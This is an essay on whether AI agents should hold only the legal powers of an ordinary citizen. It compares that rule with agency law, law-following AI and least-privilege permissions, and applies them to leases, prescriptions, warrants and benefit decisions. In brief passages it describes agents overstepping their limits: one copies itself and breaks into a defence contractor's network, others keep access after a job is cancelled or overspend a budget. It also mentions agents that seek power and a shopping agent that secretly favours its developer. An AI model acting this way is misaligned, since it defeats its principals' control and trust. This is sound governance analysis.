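# Whether AI agents should hold only the powers an ordinary citizen could exercise

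## What the principle says and how it can be read

The citizen limit is a proposed rule that an AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts on people's behalf, may do only what an ordinary person could lawfully do. An agent could book a flight or sign a contract, because ordinary people do both. It could not levy a tax, decide a lawsuit or arrest anyone on a warrant, because those acts require a public office. Even when the rule allows an act, someone must still have asked the agent to do it.

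The principle seems to have no canonical text, and much of the legal writing on AI agents starts from other rules. Readers therefore have to rely largely on one short sentence, which is less precise than it looks. Two people could accept it and still disagree about whether an agent may prescribe antibiotics, or send a town council forty thousand objections in one night.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or websites on someone's behalf. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) compares ordinary language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which plan and act with little human involvement. OpenAI's Operator, an early commercial agent released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by typing and clicking in a web browser.

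The word "agent" can mislead. In the common law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A computer program cannot be an agent, according to a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard American summary of that law. Kolt points out that the comment is qualified by the words "at present" and that scholars disagree on the question. The usual view for now is that a program is an instrument of whoever uses it, so a tenant whose software signs a lease has signed the lease. An AI agent's "powers" is therefore shorthand for how its acts can affect the legal position of its principal and of other people.

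### Powers, liberties and what an agent can do in fact

The vocabulary for legal positions comes from the American jurist Hohfeld (1919). In *Hohfeld on Rights*, he complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things, which he sorted into pairs of opposites. Two of the pairs matter for the citizen limit. A liberty, originally called a "privilege", is the absence of a duty not to do something. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026), which builds on the same scheme, explains a power as the ability to change someone's legal position. The opposite of a power is a legal disability.

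A person can have a power without the liberty to use it. A landowner who has promised a neighbour never to sell to a certain developer still has the power to do so, because the deed would transfer the land, but lacks the liberty as far as the neighbour is concerned. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), which concerns a computer language for writing norms, distinguishes the two because someone without permission to do a thing may still have the power to do it. Some liberties also involve no power. Reading a public web page is one example, since it changes nobody's legal position.

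The phrase "could not lawfully do" covers acts the law forbids, such as breaking into a house, and acts that have no legal effect when an ordinary person does them, such as typing up a search warrant. Pretending that such a warrant is valid may also be an offence. The citizen limit rules out both kinds of act for AI agents, but its distinctive effect is in cases like the warrant, because burglary is already illegal for whoever sends the agent.

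Capability is different again, because it is what an agent can in fact do, regardless of the law. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, illustrate the difference with a broker who holds an owner's goods and has a contractual power to sell them. In their simplified version of the law, bankruptcy cancels that power, but the broker still has the goods and, if the owner has already given the instruction, can go on selling them. They call this an "illegitimate ability", meaning that the agent can take an action at that moment but holds no power that covers it. A power can also outlast the ability to use it, as when the broker has sold all the goods but still has the power to sell them. An AI agent that still has the password to its user's bank account after the user has called off the job is in the position of the bankrupt broker.

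*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents, separating what an agent can technically do, the role someone has assigned it, and the limit its principal has declared on its authority. Neither capability nor role can raise that limit. A model instructed to act as a research analyst may still be able to draw up an order and request its execution. The instructions may steer it away from doing so, but they are not an enforceable boundary.

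Capability depends in turn on resources. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "affordances" for the resources and opportunities that an AI system's surroundings offer it, such as internet access or the means to send email, and "permissions" for what its developers let it do with them. For example, a system might be able to read a social media site but lack permission to post there. Permission in this sense is a software setting rather than a legal liberty, so an administrator can switch on a permission to do something illegal. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes an agent's resources, skills and powers, and its examples include a police officer's authority to make arrests.

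On its face, the citizen limit restricts legal powers and liberties but not resources or skills. An ordinary person may lawfully own a warehouse full of computers, for example.

### Four ambiguities

The phrases "ordinary person" and "any citizen" could limit an agent to what every adult may do, or also allow what only some adults may do. Both phrases include foreign residents, who can sign leases too. Most adults may not prescribe drugs, so on the "every adult" reading no agent may prescribe, even one that works for a physician. On the "some adults" reading, a physician's agent may prescribe, but taken literally, so may a plumber's agent, because some citizens may. Police officers are also citizens, so the literal "some adults" reading allows the public powers that the principle is supposed to exclude.

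A defender of the principle who wants agents to work in clinics therefore needs a middle version, in which "ordinary citizen" includes private people with whatever licences they hold and excludes officials. But someone then has to check whose licence applies, and it can only be the principal's, so the rule starts to turn into a rule about principals.

The word "every" also needs care. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) explains that children are persons in law but do not necessarily have an adult's capacity to create rights and duties by their own acts. "Every citizen" presumably does not include children, since no agent could then sign a fully binding lease for anybody.

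"Could" can mean what a citizen is lawfully allowed to do or what a citizen could manage in practice. For example, anyone may lawfully read every planning application on a large country's public registers, but no person could read them all within a week. If "could" means only "could lawfully", an agent may read them that quickly. If it also means "could manage, as a human being", the agent may not, and the limit removes much of the reason for having an agent. The one-sentence version of the principle contains the word "lawfully" and so leans toward the lawful sense, though someone who worries mainly about machine speed has reason to want the practical one.

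The principle can also be read as limiting either each act separately or all of an agent's acts together. Any citizen can send a council a letter of objection, so a rule that applies to each act separately would allow an agent to send forty thousand of them. An aggregate limit, meaning a cap on the total number, rate or combined effect of acts, would not. Existing law contains both kinds of rule. Many countries, for instance, set an aggregate limit on what one person may give to a political campaign, however small each gift.

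The last ambiguity is whether the limit applies to each agent or to all the agents a person runs. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which bring in other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues think it is hard to say whether the original and its copies are one actor or eighteen. This matters for the citizen limit because, if it applies to each agent separately, a person running a thousand agents would have the powers of a thousand citizens.

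Arbel and colleagues also distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each AI action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which sorts AIs into distinct and lasting actors with their own goals. Thin identification is enough to limit the combined actions of a person's agents, but limiting each agent separately requires thick identification, which they consider far harder for AIs than for humans. A per-agent limit would also give people a reason to split one agent into many.

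If the rule applies to each act separately, it makes no difference how many agents act. Whether the rule covers one agent or all of them together therefore matters only if it sets an aggregate limit, which leaves twelve readings instead of sixteen. The most natural reading, and the sensible default, is that each act must be one that any adult could lawfully do without a licence or an office.

### Three other rules

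Under the principal limit, an agent may do only what its own principal could do and has authorised. This rule draws on the common law. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* include a provision that an individual can act through an agent only with the capacity the individual would have "if acting in person", with an exception for acts that the law does not allow anyone to delegate. The limit therefore varies with the principal. A judge's agent could be authorised to do more than a shopkeeper's, and a child's agent less.

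In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose agents that are loyal to their principals only within the law and refuse illegal acts, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes one way to specify this, which is to design agents to refrain from conduct that would be a legal wrong if a human engaged in it. Law-following AI does not cap an agent's powers. An agent that helps a tax office tax people lawfully satisfies the rule, but it would break the citizen limit if it issued the assessments itself.

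The idea of limiting permissions to one task comes from computer security, where the principle of least privilege has long been standard. *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends restricting every permission to the minimum an AI system needs to complete its task, a rule that does not refer to the law.

The citizen limit allows an agent to do only what any adult may lawfully do. The principal limit allows only acts that the principal may lawfully do and has authorised. Law-following AI allows any act that is lawful in the circumstances, and task permissions allow only the acts the task needs. A designer could build an agent that obeys all four rules. The dispute is over which of them should be binding, and whether the citizen limit excludes anything worth excluding that the others would allow.

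### The same agent with four principals

Suppose a company runs a rental assistant, an agent that finds flats and signs leases. A private tenant, a 17-year-old, a physician and a police officer each ask it to do three things: sign a lease for them, issue a prescription for a patient, and search someone's home without that person's consent, for example by taking the footage from the indoor cameras. The officer has a valid warrant that covers the search.

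The law on all three varies from place to place, so the table is based on law typical of common-law countries. Adults can bind themselves to a lease, but a 17-year-old who signs one can usually back out of it. Only licensed professionals may prescribe medication, and only an official with legal authority, such as a warrant, may search a home against the occupant's wishes. A "yes" in the table means only that the rule does not forbid the action.

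| Request | Who asks | Citizen limit (default reading) | Principal limit | Law-following AI | Permissions for rental work only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a lease | Tenant, physician or officer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sign a lease | 17-year-old | Yes | Only a lease the minor can usually cancel | Yes, since signing is not a legal wrong | Yes |
| Issue a prescription | Physician | No | Yes, if the physician may delegate it | Yes, if the law lets software issue it | No |
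| Issue a prescription | Tenant, 17-year-old or officer | No | No | No | No |
| Search a home | Officer with a warrant | No | Yes, if the officer may delegate it | Yes, if the law lets software carry it out | No |
| Search a home | Tenant, 17-year-old or physician | No | No | No | No |

The rules give different results in three of the six rows. Under the citizen limit, the agent can sign the 17-year-old's lease because it is compared with an adult. Under the principal limit, the lease has no more force than if the minor had signed it. The landlord gets a cancellable lease either way, because a limit on AI agents cannot give the minor a legal capacity that the law withholds. But the designer of the rental assistant has a reason to check the customer's age only under the principal limit.

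The split is sharper for the physician and the officer, because the citizen limit takes away the acts that define their jobs. Taking away the officer's acts is the purpose of the limit, but taking away the physician's looks more like a side effect, which the middle version of "any citizen" would reverse. The principal limit and law-following AI both permit the act if existing law allows it to be done through software, but neither rule settles whether the law allows this. The test of what would be a wrong "if a human did it" also does not specify which human, which matters here because writing a prescription is illegal for a tenant but not for a physician.

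The last column matches the citizen limit in every row only because the assistant is set up for rental work. If it were set up for clinic work, the entries would reverse. It would issue prescriptions and sign no leases, and its software permissions would let it prescribe for the tenant as well as for the physician. Task permissions also don't prevent illegal conduct within the task. If the tenant asks the rental assistant to attach a forged payslip to an application, its permissions allow this because they cover attaching documents. The other three rules all forbid it, provided the principal limit refers to what the principal could *lawfully* do.

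### What the choice turns on

The table cannot show which rule to prefer, partly because each request in it is for a single act and none of the four people is trying to acquire much.

Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or options because they help with almost any goal. An ordinary person may lawfully buy shares, rent servers and hire staff, so it is unclear whether limiting an agent to the same legal powers would restrain its power-seeking or only keep it out of public office.

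The number and speed of an agent's actions raise a separate problem. The citizen limit is based on what people can do, and people tire, sleep and have other things to do. It is unclear whether an act that is harmless when a person does it twice a year is still ordinary when an agent does it all night. It is also unclear whether a limit on the total number of such acts could deal with this without making agents useless.

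The value of the citizen limit also depends on how much agency law already provides. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) presents authority as one of that law's main limits on agents. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably understands its principal to have authorised. For the private tenant, the citizen limit and the principal limit gave the same answer to all three requests, so if the law of authority works well for AI agents, the citizen limit may add little outside the professions and public office. It is less certain that the law does work well for them. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, how often it should ask for consent, or whether it may delegate parts of the job to other agents.

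## The case for the citizen limit

No author seems to have defended the citizen limit in exactly this form, so its best defence has to draw on work about other subjects. Dicey, in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution*, explained why English officials answer to the same courts as everyone else. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan asked whether AI systems should count as legal persons, and several lawyers asked who pays when software does harm. The argument that a limit stated in familiar terms is easy to check comes from no particular author.

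### Equality before the law

The Victorian jurist Dicey, in a book first published in 1885, used "the rule of law" to mean, among other things, that a prime minister, a constable or a tax collector who acts without legal justification is as responsible for it as any private person. Orders from a superior were no excuse. He wrote that the law reports were full of officials, including colonial governors, secretaries of state and army officers, whom the courts had punished or ordered to pay damages in their personal capacity for going beyond their authority.

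This is equality of liability, and it leaves powers unequal. Gardner (2012), in *Criminals in Uniform*, points out that Dicey never denied this inequality of powers. Police officers have extra permissions to enter land, seize goods and detain people, but an officer sued for trespass has to plead the permission as a defence in an ordinary court, like anyone else. Some private people hold such permissions too, such as employees of utility companies, who may enter land, and private bailiffs, who may seize goods.

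Getting from Dicey to the citizen limit therefore takes another step. One possible argument is that extra permissions are tolerable only because the person who holds them has something to lose. A constable who breaks down the wrong door can lose money, a career or even liberty. An AI agent has none of these to lose, so on this view it shouldn't have the extra permissions. It can still do ordinary things, because whoever sent it is responsible for them.

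But a constable could also be held liable for what an agent does. If a constable sends a drone into the wrong house, the occupants can sue the constable much as if the constable had walked in. By this reasoning, an agent may use official powers as long as some official is liable for the result, which is roughly what the principal limit already provides. A defender of the citizen limit therefore needs a reason to treat official power as special.

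According to Gardner, the legal theorist Malcolm Thorburn objects that if police officers are just citizens who are paid to do certain things, as Dicey's view implies, there is no reason of principle against privatising the police, the prisons or the army. There would presumably be none against handing them to software either. Gardner replies that a defender of Dicey can still think holding office makes a moral difference. Police officers have a duty to protect people, on top of everyone's duty not to kill, so a killing by an officer on duty is worse than the same killing by a passer-by and harder to justify. One of his examples is Jean Charles de Menezes, whom police shot dead at a London Underground station in 2005 after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. Gardner does not go on to argue that policing must stay public, though he thinks that would be a fairly short step. The step looks even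 shorter for AI agents, because it is hard to see how an agent could owe people protection, even if a company designed it to protect them.

The citizen's arrest is an awkward case for the limit, because the law sometimes lets an ordinary person arrest someone. On the default reading, a shop's agent could lock the doors on a suspected thief whenever a shopkeeper lawfully could. Thorburn and Gardner disagree here too, since Thorburn regards a person who makes such an arrest as a public official for the moment and Gardner does not. Anyone who wants to bar agents from making any arrests has to side with Thorburn and accept that some powers are public even though every citizen has them.

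### Institutions built for ordinary acts

Courts, police and markets deal every day with the things ordinary people do. If an agent signs a bad lease, the landlord and tenant already have tenancy law and a place to take their dispute. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people assume. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law can give weight to what an AI system does by attributing its conduct to people, which keeps humans responsible and makes legal personhood for AI unnecessary.

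Most ordinary acts need somebody else's consent. A landlord can turn down an agent's offer, and a shop can decline its order, so another person has a chance to catch a mistake before it takes effect. A taxpayer can't decline a tax assessment. Tribunals can hear appeals and courts can strike down unlawful decisions, but only afterwards, and the taxpayer may have to pay in the meantime. This difference seems to be the best reason for drawing the line at public power, although some ordinary acts, such as posting an accusation online, need nobody's consent either.

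Existing institutions also need to know whom they are dealing with. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, thinks that important preconditions for law are missing when agents act, including ways to identify the responsible people, trace causes and ensure there is money to pay for harm. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, calls for new systems to register and identify autonomous agents. Tenancy law is little use to a landlord who cannot find out whose agent signed the lease. The citizen limit does not identify anyone, so it needs at least the "thin" identification that ties each act to a human. It also does not address an agent that gathers power through lawful purchases, which markets exist to allow.

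### A human who can be questioned

Rajagopalan notes in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years. Her examples are the Roman *universitas* (a body such as a town or guild that could hold property), the corporation, the Hindu idol, the waqf (an Islamic endowment) and the river. Human officeholders acted for each of them, and the law could find, question, prosecute and replace those officeholders. For instance, Indian law treats a particular Hindu deity as a person, but a human lawyer had to tell India's Supreme Court in July 2018 that the deity's rights were being disregarded.

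Unlike an idol, which has legal status but does nothing, an AI agent does a great deal without any legal status, sometimes with no identifiable human responsible for it. Rajagopalan sorts agents into those that one firm builds and deploys, those with a separate but known developer and deployer, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. She applies agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability to each group. All five fail, at different points, when nobody knows who made or deployed the agent.

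She concludes that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Merely declaring an agent a person would let a plaintiff name it in a lawsuit, but would not provide a representative, assets or a way to make the agent stop. She would instead borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. Her scheme has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's lifetime, and suspension. As summarised by Marginal Revolution, the paper proposes no cap on the powers an agent may hold, so a registered, insured agent with a known operator could satisfy all six layers and still issue tax assessments.

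A defender of the citizen limit has to take the argument further than she does. If the law requires a human officeholder to look after a temple's land, there is more reason to require one for powers that people cannot refuse. But the officeholder need not make every decision. The head of a tax office could be responsible for assessments issued by software, much as company directors are responsible for what their company's computers do.

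If there is an obstacle to holding officials accountable for an AI agent's decisions, it is that they may be unable to explain those decisions. Suppose a taxpayer asks why she owes another £4,000, and the head of the tax office can say only that the software produced the figure. The government can prosecute or replace the head, but questioning the head is pointless. The agent could write out reasons, probably at greater length than an official would. These would help the taxpayer only if they actually led to the figure, and with current systems it can be hard to tell whether they did.

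Human officials can also refuse their superiors' orders. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that if AI ran the bureaucracy and obeyed every order, leaders could "wear the state like an exoskeleton" and bypass the people who now restrain them. Officials often obey bad orders, and a leader can sack those who don't, but sacking several thousand people takes time and everyone can see it happening. O'Keefe and colleagues would address the same danger by having government AI agents refuse illegal orders, whereas the citizen limit would keep the offices in human hands.

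### A limit that is easy to check and to undo

An auditor can check the citizen limit by going through a log of an agent's acts and asking whether each one required a public office. Issuing a parking fine does, for example, but signing a lease does not. The auditor doesn't need to know how the model works or predict its future behavior. A rule against agents becoming "too powerful" would give the auditor nothing definite to look for. But the test is this simple only once "ordinary citizen" has been defined. If an agent wrote a prescription, the auditor would have to know whether the term includes physicians.

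The claim that the limit is easy to undo could mean that ordinary acts are easy to reverse, since buyers can return goods and courts can set contracts aside. This is only partly convincing, because people can also appeal official decisions, and nobody can recall a private photograph once an agent has posted it.

The argument is more persuasive when applied to the limit itself. A government that begins with no agents in public office can appoint some later. If it begins by letting agents decide every benefit claim and then changes its mind, it first has to find and train thousands of caseworkers.

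### Work already reserved to officials

The United States has long drawn a similar line for private companies. Section *7.503 Policy* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the federal government's rulebook for buying goods and services, forbids agencies to contract out "inherently governmental functions". Its twenty examples include conducting criminal investigations, deciding cases, holding hearings on a person's eligibility for government programmes, and collecting taxes unless a statute allows a contractor to do it. It also lists nineteen kinds of work that contractors may generally do, such as advising officials on the law and helping to prepare replies to freedom-of-information requests.

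That is the text as of 13 March 2026. A rewrite of the whole regulation is under way, and Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026) says comments on the first proposed rules are due by 23 July. The overhauled Part 7 of the FAR keeps the ban and requires "effective official control" over how contractors perform.

The ban was not written for software. FAR's *Subpart 7.5* (2026) applies to contracts for services, so it might stop an agency from paying an AI company to decide claims, but it does not obviously stop the agency from running an agent on its own computers to decide them.

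Even so, the contractor rule suggests that, for public work, the citizen limit could allow an agent to do whatever the office may lawfully hire a private contractor to do. Taken literally, the limit would keep an agent in a benefits office from reading the claims it was supposed to sort, because an ordinary person has no right to read a stranger's benefit file. But the FAR list of permitted work includes jobs that give contractors access to sensitive information, because an agency can let private people see a file without making them officials.

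This version is workable but looser. The same list of permitted work includes prisoner detention and transport, which few people would count among an ordinary citizen's powers. A government could also expand what its agents may do by outsourcing more work.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main rule on automated decisions, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, describes the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. One exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A parliament can therefore hand a class of public decisions to software by passing a statute, so Article 22 does not reserve those decisions to officials in the way the citizen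 limit would.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text left the change out. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come. The existing article applies unless those negotiations lead to an amendment.

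### A benefit claim, a warrant and a tax bill

The table shows how the contractor version of the citizen limit would divide three pieces of public work. Existing law in some countries divides them differently.

| Task | What an agent could prepare | What only an official could do |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits decision | Check the form, ask for missing papers, compare the claim with records, work out the amount, draft reasons | Settle disputed facts, grant or refuse the claim, hold any hearing, release the money |
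| Warrant application | Organise the evidence, check the address, list facts that point the other way, draft the application | Swear that the application is true (police officer), issue or refuse the warrant (judge), carry out the search (police) |
| Tax assessment | Match the return with reports from employers and banks, calculate the tax, flag gaps, draft the notice | Decide doubtful points, issue the assessment, enforce payment |

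The warrant is the easiest to divide. A typist or a paralegal could do everything in the middle column. The officer then swears to the contents and risks prosecution for lying, and the judge can ask questions and refuse. The main danger is an omission. If the agent leaves out a report that the suspect moved away in March, the officer may honestly swear to a misleading document.

Suppose a benefits claimant's former partner sleeps at her flat three nights a week, and the amount she receives depends on whether the two count as a couple. An agent can collect the tenancy agreement, bank statements and earlier rulings on similar households. An official has to decide from these whether the two count as a couple, and should be able to explain the decision to the claimant.

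The tax assessment fits the limit least well. For an employee with one salary and no deductions, nothing is left to decide once the agent has done the arithmetic. Yet issuing the assessment imposes a debt, which no ordinary person can do to a stranger, so the limit requires an official to issue it. The FAR makes a small exception in a similar situation, letting contractors collect charges from visitors to places such as national parks, where the amount is "easily calculated or predetermined" and the money is easy to control.

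### Governments will want agents that decide

A ministry with a backlog of 200,000 claims will want an agent that does more than draft letters. Some governments allowed computers to make official decisions long before the current generation of agents. German tax offices may issue fully automated assessments when nothing in the case needs an official's attention. Since 1998, British social security law has allowed a computer to make benefit decisions, provided that an official is responsible for its operation.

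Supporters of the citizen limit can reply that preparation probably takes more of a caseworker's day than the final decision, so the ministry would still get much of what it wants. They could also make an exception for arithmetic. If any two competent officials would have to reach the same figure from the same facts, the agent is only applying a decision that humans made when they wrote the rule. The exception would cover the employee with one salary but not the claimant with the former partner. The auditor would then have to judge whether a decision left room for discretion as well as whether it needed an office. The extra work is probably worth it, because any finance ministry would soon abandon a limit that outlawed routine tax arithmetic.

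The limit is harder to defend if agents become better than officials at decisions that do involve judgement. Suppose officials get eight claims in a hundred wrong and an agent gets three wrong. Leaving the decisions to officials would then mean five more mistakes in every hundred claims, and some of those mistakes would deny families rent money they were owed. A defender of the limit must either argue that having a decision-maker who can be questioned and replaced is worth that many errors, or let officials see the agent's answer before they decide. The second option recovers most of the accuracy, but it also gives officials less and less reason to disagree with the agent.

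### When the signature is a formality

An official who signs 400 decisions in a seven-hour day has about a minute for each. That is enough time to read the agent's recommendation but hardly enough to read the file. The agent would in practice be exercising the public power, even though the arrangement would formally satisfy the limit.

The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, which the campaign group Liberties counts among the controversies over automated decisions, suggests how this can go wrong. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. One of its tools was software that scored applications for risk and sent those with high scores to officials for manual review. The officials weren't told why a score was high, so they were badly placed to correct the process.

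Regulators and courts already recognise the problem. Before an agency hires a contractor, the FAR requires a written determination that none of the work is inherently governmental. The assessment is supposed to emphasise how far the arrangement restricts officials' discretion, decision-making responsibility or accountability. If agencies applied that test to software, it would cover an official who has a minute per file. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word could have been an easy loophole. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023, when it held that an automated credit score was itself a decision under Article 22 if lenders drew strongly on it.

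An office can also test whether its officials are really deciding. It could give them some files without the agent's recommendation and compare the results, or plant mistakes in some drafts and count how many the officials catch. If they catch two in fifty, their signature is a formality, even if their job description gives them the decision. A low rate of disagreement with the agent would not show this on its own, since the agent might be right most of the time.

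Even if an official signs decisions without reviewing them, the courts can still hold her responsible, which satisfies part of Dicey's demand. But she then has to answer for decisions she had no time to make. An office that cannot check its software's decisions properly would do better to admit that the software decides and to put a named official in charge of it, as the British benefits law does. This would break the citizen limit openly, but claimants would at least know that they were appealing a decision made by software.

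## The case for using the principal's own authority as the limit

British benefits law lets a computer decide claims because a particular official is responsible for it. The principal limit extends this idea to every AI agent, so each may do only what its principal could do and has authorised.

The main attraction of this rule is that agents add nothing to the legal powers people already have. Each agent borrows part of somebody's authority, so a country with a million agents has the same judges, prescribers and property owners as before. The rule also avoids the question of whether "ordinary citizen" includes physicians. And courts have spent centuries deciding cases about people who exceeded their instructions, invented them, or kept acting after they had ended. Those cases are about humans, though, and the lawyer who drafted the standard American summary of them thinks they don't cover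 software.

### How one person gets authority from another

Section 1.01 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* defines agency as a fiduciary relationship to which both sides consent. The agent must put the principal's interests ahead of his own when acting for the principal. If a woman goes abroad and a friend agrees to sell her car for her, the friend is her agent, even if they write nothing down.

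The friend has actual authority to do something if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what she has communicated to him that she wants him to do it (section 2.01). A wish she kept to herself gives him no authority, and neither does his own unfounded belief about what she wants. Section 2.02 adds whatever is necessary or incidental to her purpose, so he may also advertise the car and let buyers test-drive it. His authority can end without her telling him. If she told him in March to take any offer above $8,000, and in April he learns that collectors pay $40,000 for that model, he should realise the old instruction no longer reflects what she wants.

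The "reasonably believes" test is awkward to apply to software. A court could instead ask what a sensible person would have understood from the same prompt, settings and past dealings, without asking whether the program believed anything.

Apparent authority protects outsiders. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did (section 2.03). An agent therefore can't create it alone. If the friend tells a buyer that he may also sell the owner's boat, the owner keeps her boat. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the owner sends the friend to a dealer and later dismisses him but forgets to tell the dealer, the dealer can keep relying on him for as long as that is reasonable.

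The limit comes from sections 3.04 and 3.05. Under section 3.05, almost anyone can serve as an agent, so a 15-year-old can sell his mother's bicycle for her, and the sale is as valid as if she had made it. Under the "if acting in person" rule in section 3.04, the sale depends on the mother's capacity rather than her son's.

The principal must have this capacity when the agent acts, which matters more for software that runs for years. Suppose an agent pays an elderly man's bills and he develops dementia. Under section 3.08, his loss of capacity ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found him incapable. While he is still well, he can sign a document that keeps the authority in force after he loses capacity. The citizen limit has no equivalent rules, because its hypothetical ordinary adult is always competent.

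An agent who stays within his authority can still misuse it, and the Restatement's duties address this. The duty of loyalty, as set out in the provisions in Open Casebook, bars an agent from taking a secret commission from a seller, acting for the other side of the deal, competing with the principal, or using her confidential information for anyone else. The duty of obedience requires him to act only within his actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on why AI agents fit this law badly, also lists a duty of care, meaning the diligence and competence expected in the circumstances, and a duty to keep the principal informed.

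A shopping agent that stays under budget but always picks the shop that pays its developer breaks none of the limits on power described so far, though it acts as a disloyal human agent would. Under section 8.06, the principal can consent to such a conflict of interest only after the agent has disclosed the facts that matter, and only for a specific transaction or a type of transaction she could expect. A disclosure buried in long terms of service might well fail that test.

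### Votes, oaths and offices

Section 3.04 makes an exception for non-delegable acts, which count in law only if the person does them herself. Voting in a public election is the clearest example. An American voter can't appoint someone else to vote for her, so if an agent chooses a candidate and returns the ballot, it isn't her vote, even if she asked the agent to do this and would have picked the same candidate. Yet the agent seems to be doing something any citizen may do, since any adult citizen may vote.

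A defender of the citizen limit could answer that the act is really "casting another person's vote", which no citizen may do. That is fair, but signing a lease for a tenant is also signing another person's lease, and the limit is supposed to allow that. The defender could fix this by asking what an ordinary person could lawfully do *as somebody else's agent*. This gives the right answer for both the lease and the vote, but it relies on the law of agency.

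The law allows some votes to be delegated, so whether a person must act for herself depends on the act. Section 3.12 lets a shareholder give someone else a proxy to vote her shares. Britain lets some electors appoint a proxy for public elections, but the proxy must be a person entitled to vote in that election, which excludes software. Witnesses and jurors can't send substitutes. An agent that can't vote for someone may still research the candidates, remind her of the deadline and fill in her registration form for her to sign.

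Public offices work similarly, which makes the principal limit tighter than it first looks. If a statute gives a power to a particular official, the common law presumes that she must use it herself. A judge may have a clerk draft the judgment but not decide the case. British courts relax the presumption for ministers, whose civil servants may decide in the minister's name. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian appeal court held by two to one that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision to waive interest a taxpayer owed, because no official had made up his mind to waive it.

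A principal limit that included these rules would therefore keep agents out of many of the jobs that the citizen limit reserves for humans. This exclusion is weaker because a legislature can lift it one office at a time. Defenders of the citizen limit will see that as the problem, but it could equally be an advantage, since the legislature would have to name the power it was handing over.

### An agent told to spend $500 spends $900

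Suppose a café owner tells her human assistant to buy a used coffee grinder for up to $500, and he orders one from a dealer for $900. Whether the owner has to pay depends on what she told the assistant and the dealer, and on what she does next.

The assistant had no actual authority for this purchase, because he could not reasonably have believed that "up to $500" covered $900. He might have had it if she had said "about $500, but get a good one", or if she had paid without complaint the last three times he went over budget, since she can also communicate what she wants through past practice.

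The dealer may still be able to hold her to the price through apparent authority. If she had written to the dealer that her assistant did the café's buying, and had mentioned no limit, the dealer could reasonably believe that a $900 grinder was within his job. She would then have to pay, but could recover her loss from the assistant, who broke his duty to stay within his authority. She would owe nothing if the dealer had seen the $500 limit in an email, because the belief would then be unreasonable, or if the dealer had relied only on the assistant's own word.

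A separate rule applies when the dealer thinks the assistant is buying for himself. Under section 2.06, the owner can't use a secret instruction to escape liability if a dealer who knew about her would reasonably have assumed that the assistant had authority to make the purchase. Otherwise, an owner could conceal her role and reveal the $500 limit only when a purchase turned out badly.

Even if the agent had neither kind of authority, the owner can bind herself to the purchase afterwards by ratifying it. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) describes ratification as affirming an unauthorised act, or accepting its benefits, with knowledge of the material facts. If she reads the invoice and then uses the grinder for a month, she has ratified the purchase and owes $900. If she uses it believing it cost $450, she has not ratified the purchase, at least until she finds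 out the real price. She can't keep the grinder and ratify only the first $500, because she must ratify the whole transaction or none of it.

She can also become liable to the dealer under section 2.05 if she sees the order confirmation, realises that the dealer thinks she approved the order, and does nothing while the dealer ships the grinder across the country.

These rules divide the risk sensibly because there is always a person to bear it. When the owner doesn't have to pay, the dealer can usually claim its loss from the assistant, who wrongly presented himself as authorised. An AI agent has no money, so the loss must fall on the owner, the dealer or the company that made the agent. *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide by the law firm FKKS, suggests asking which human or company was best placed to prevent the harm. Here, that might be the developer, if its product let users set a budget and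 then ignored it.

### Whether software can be an agent in law

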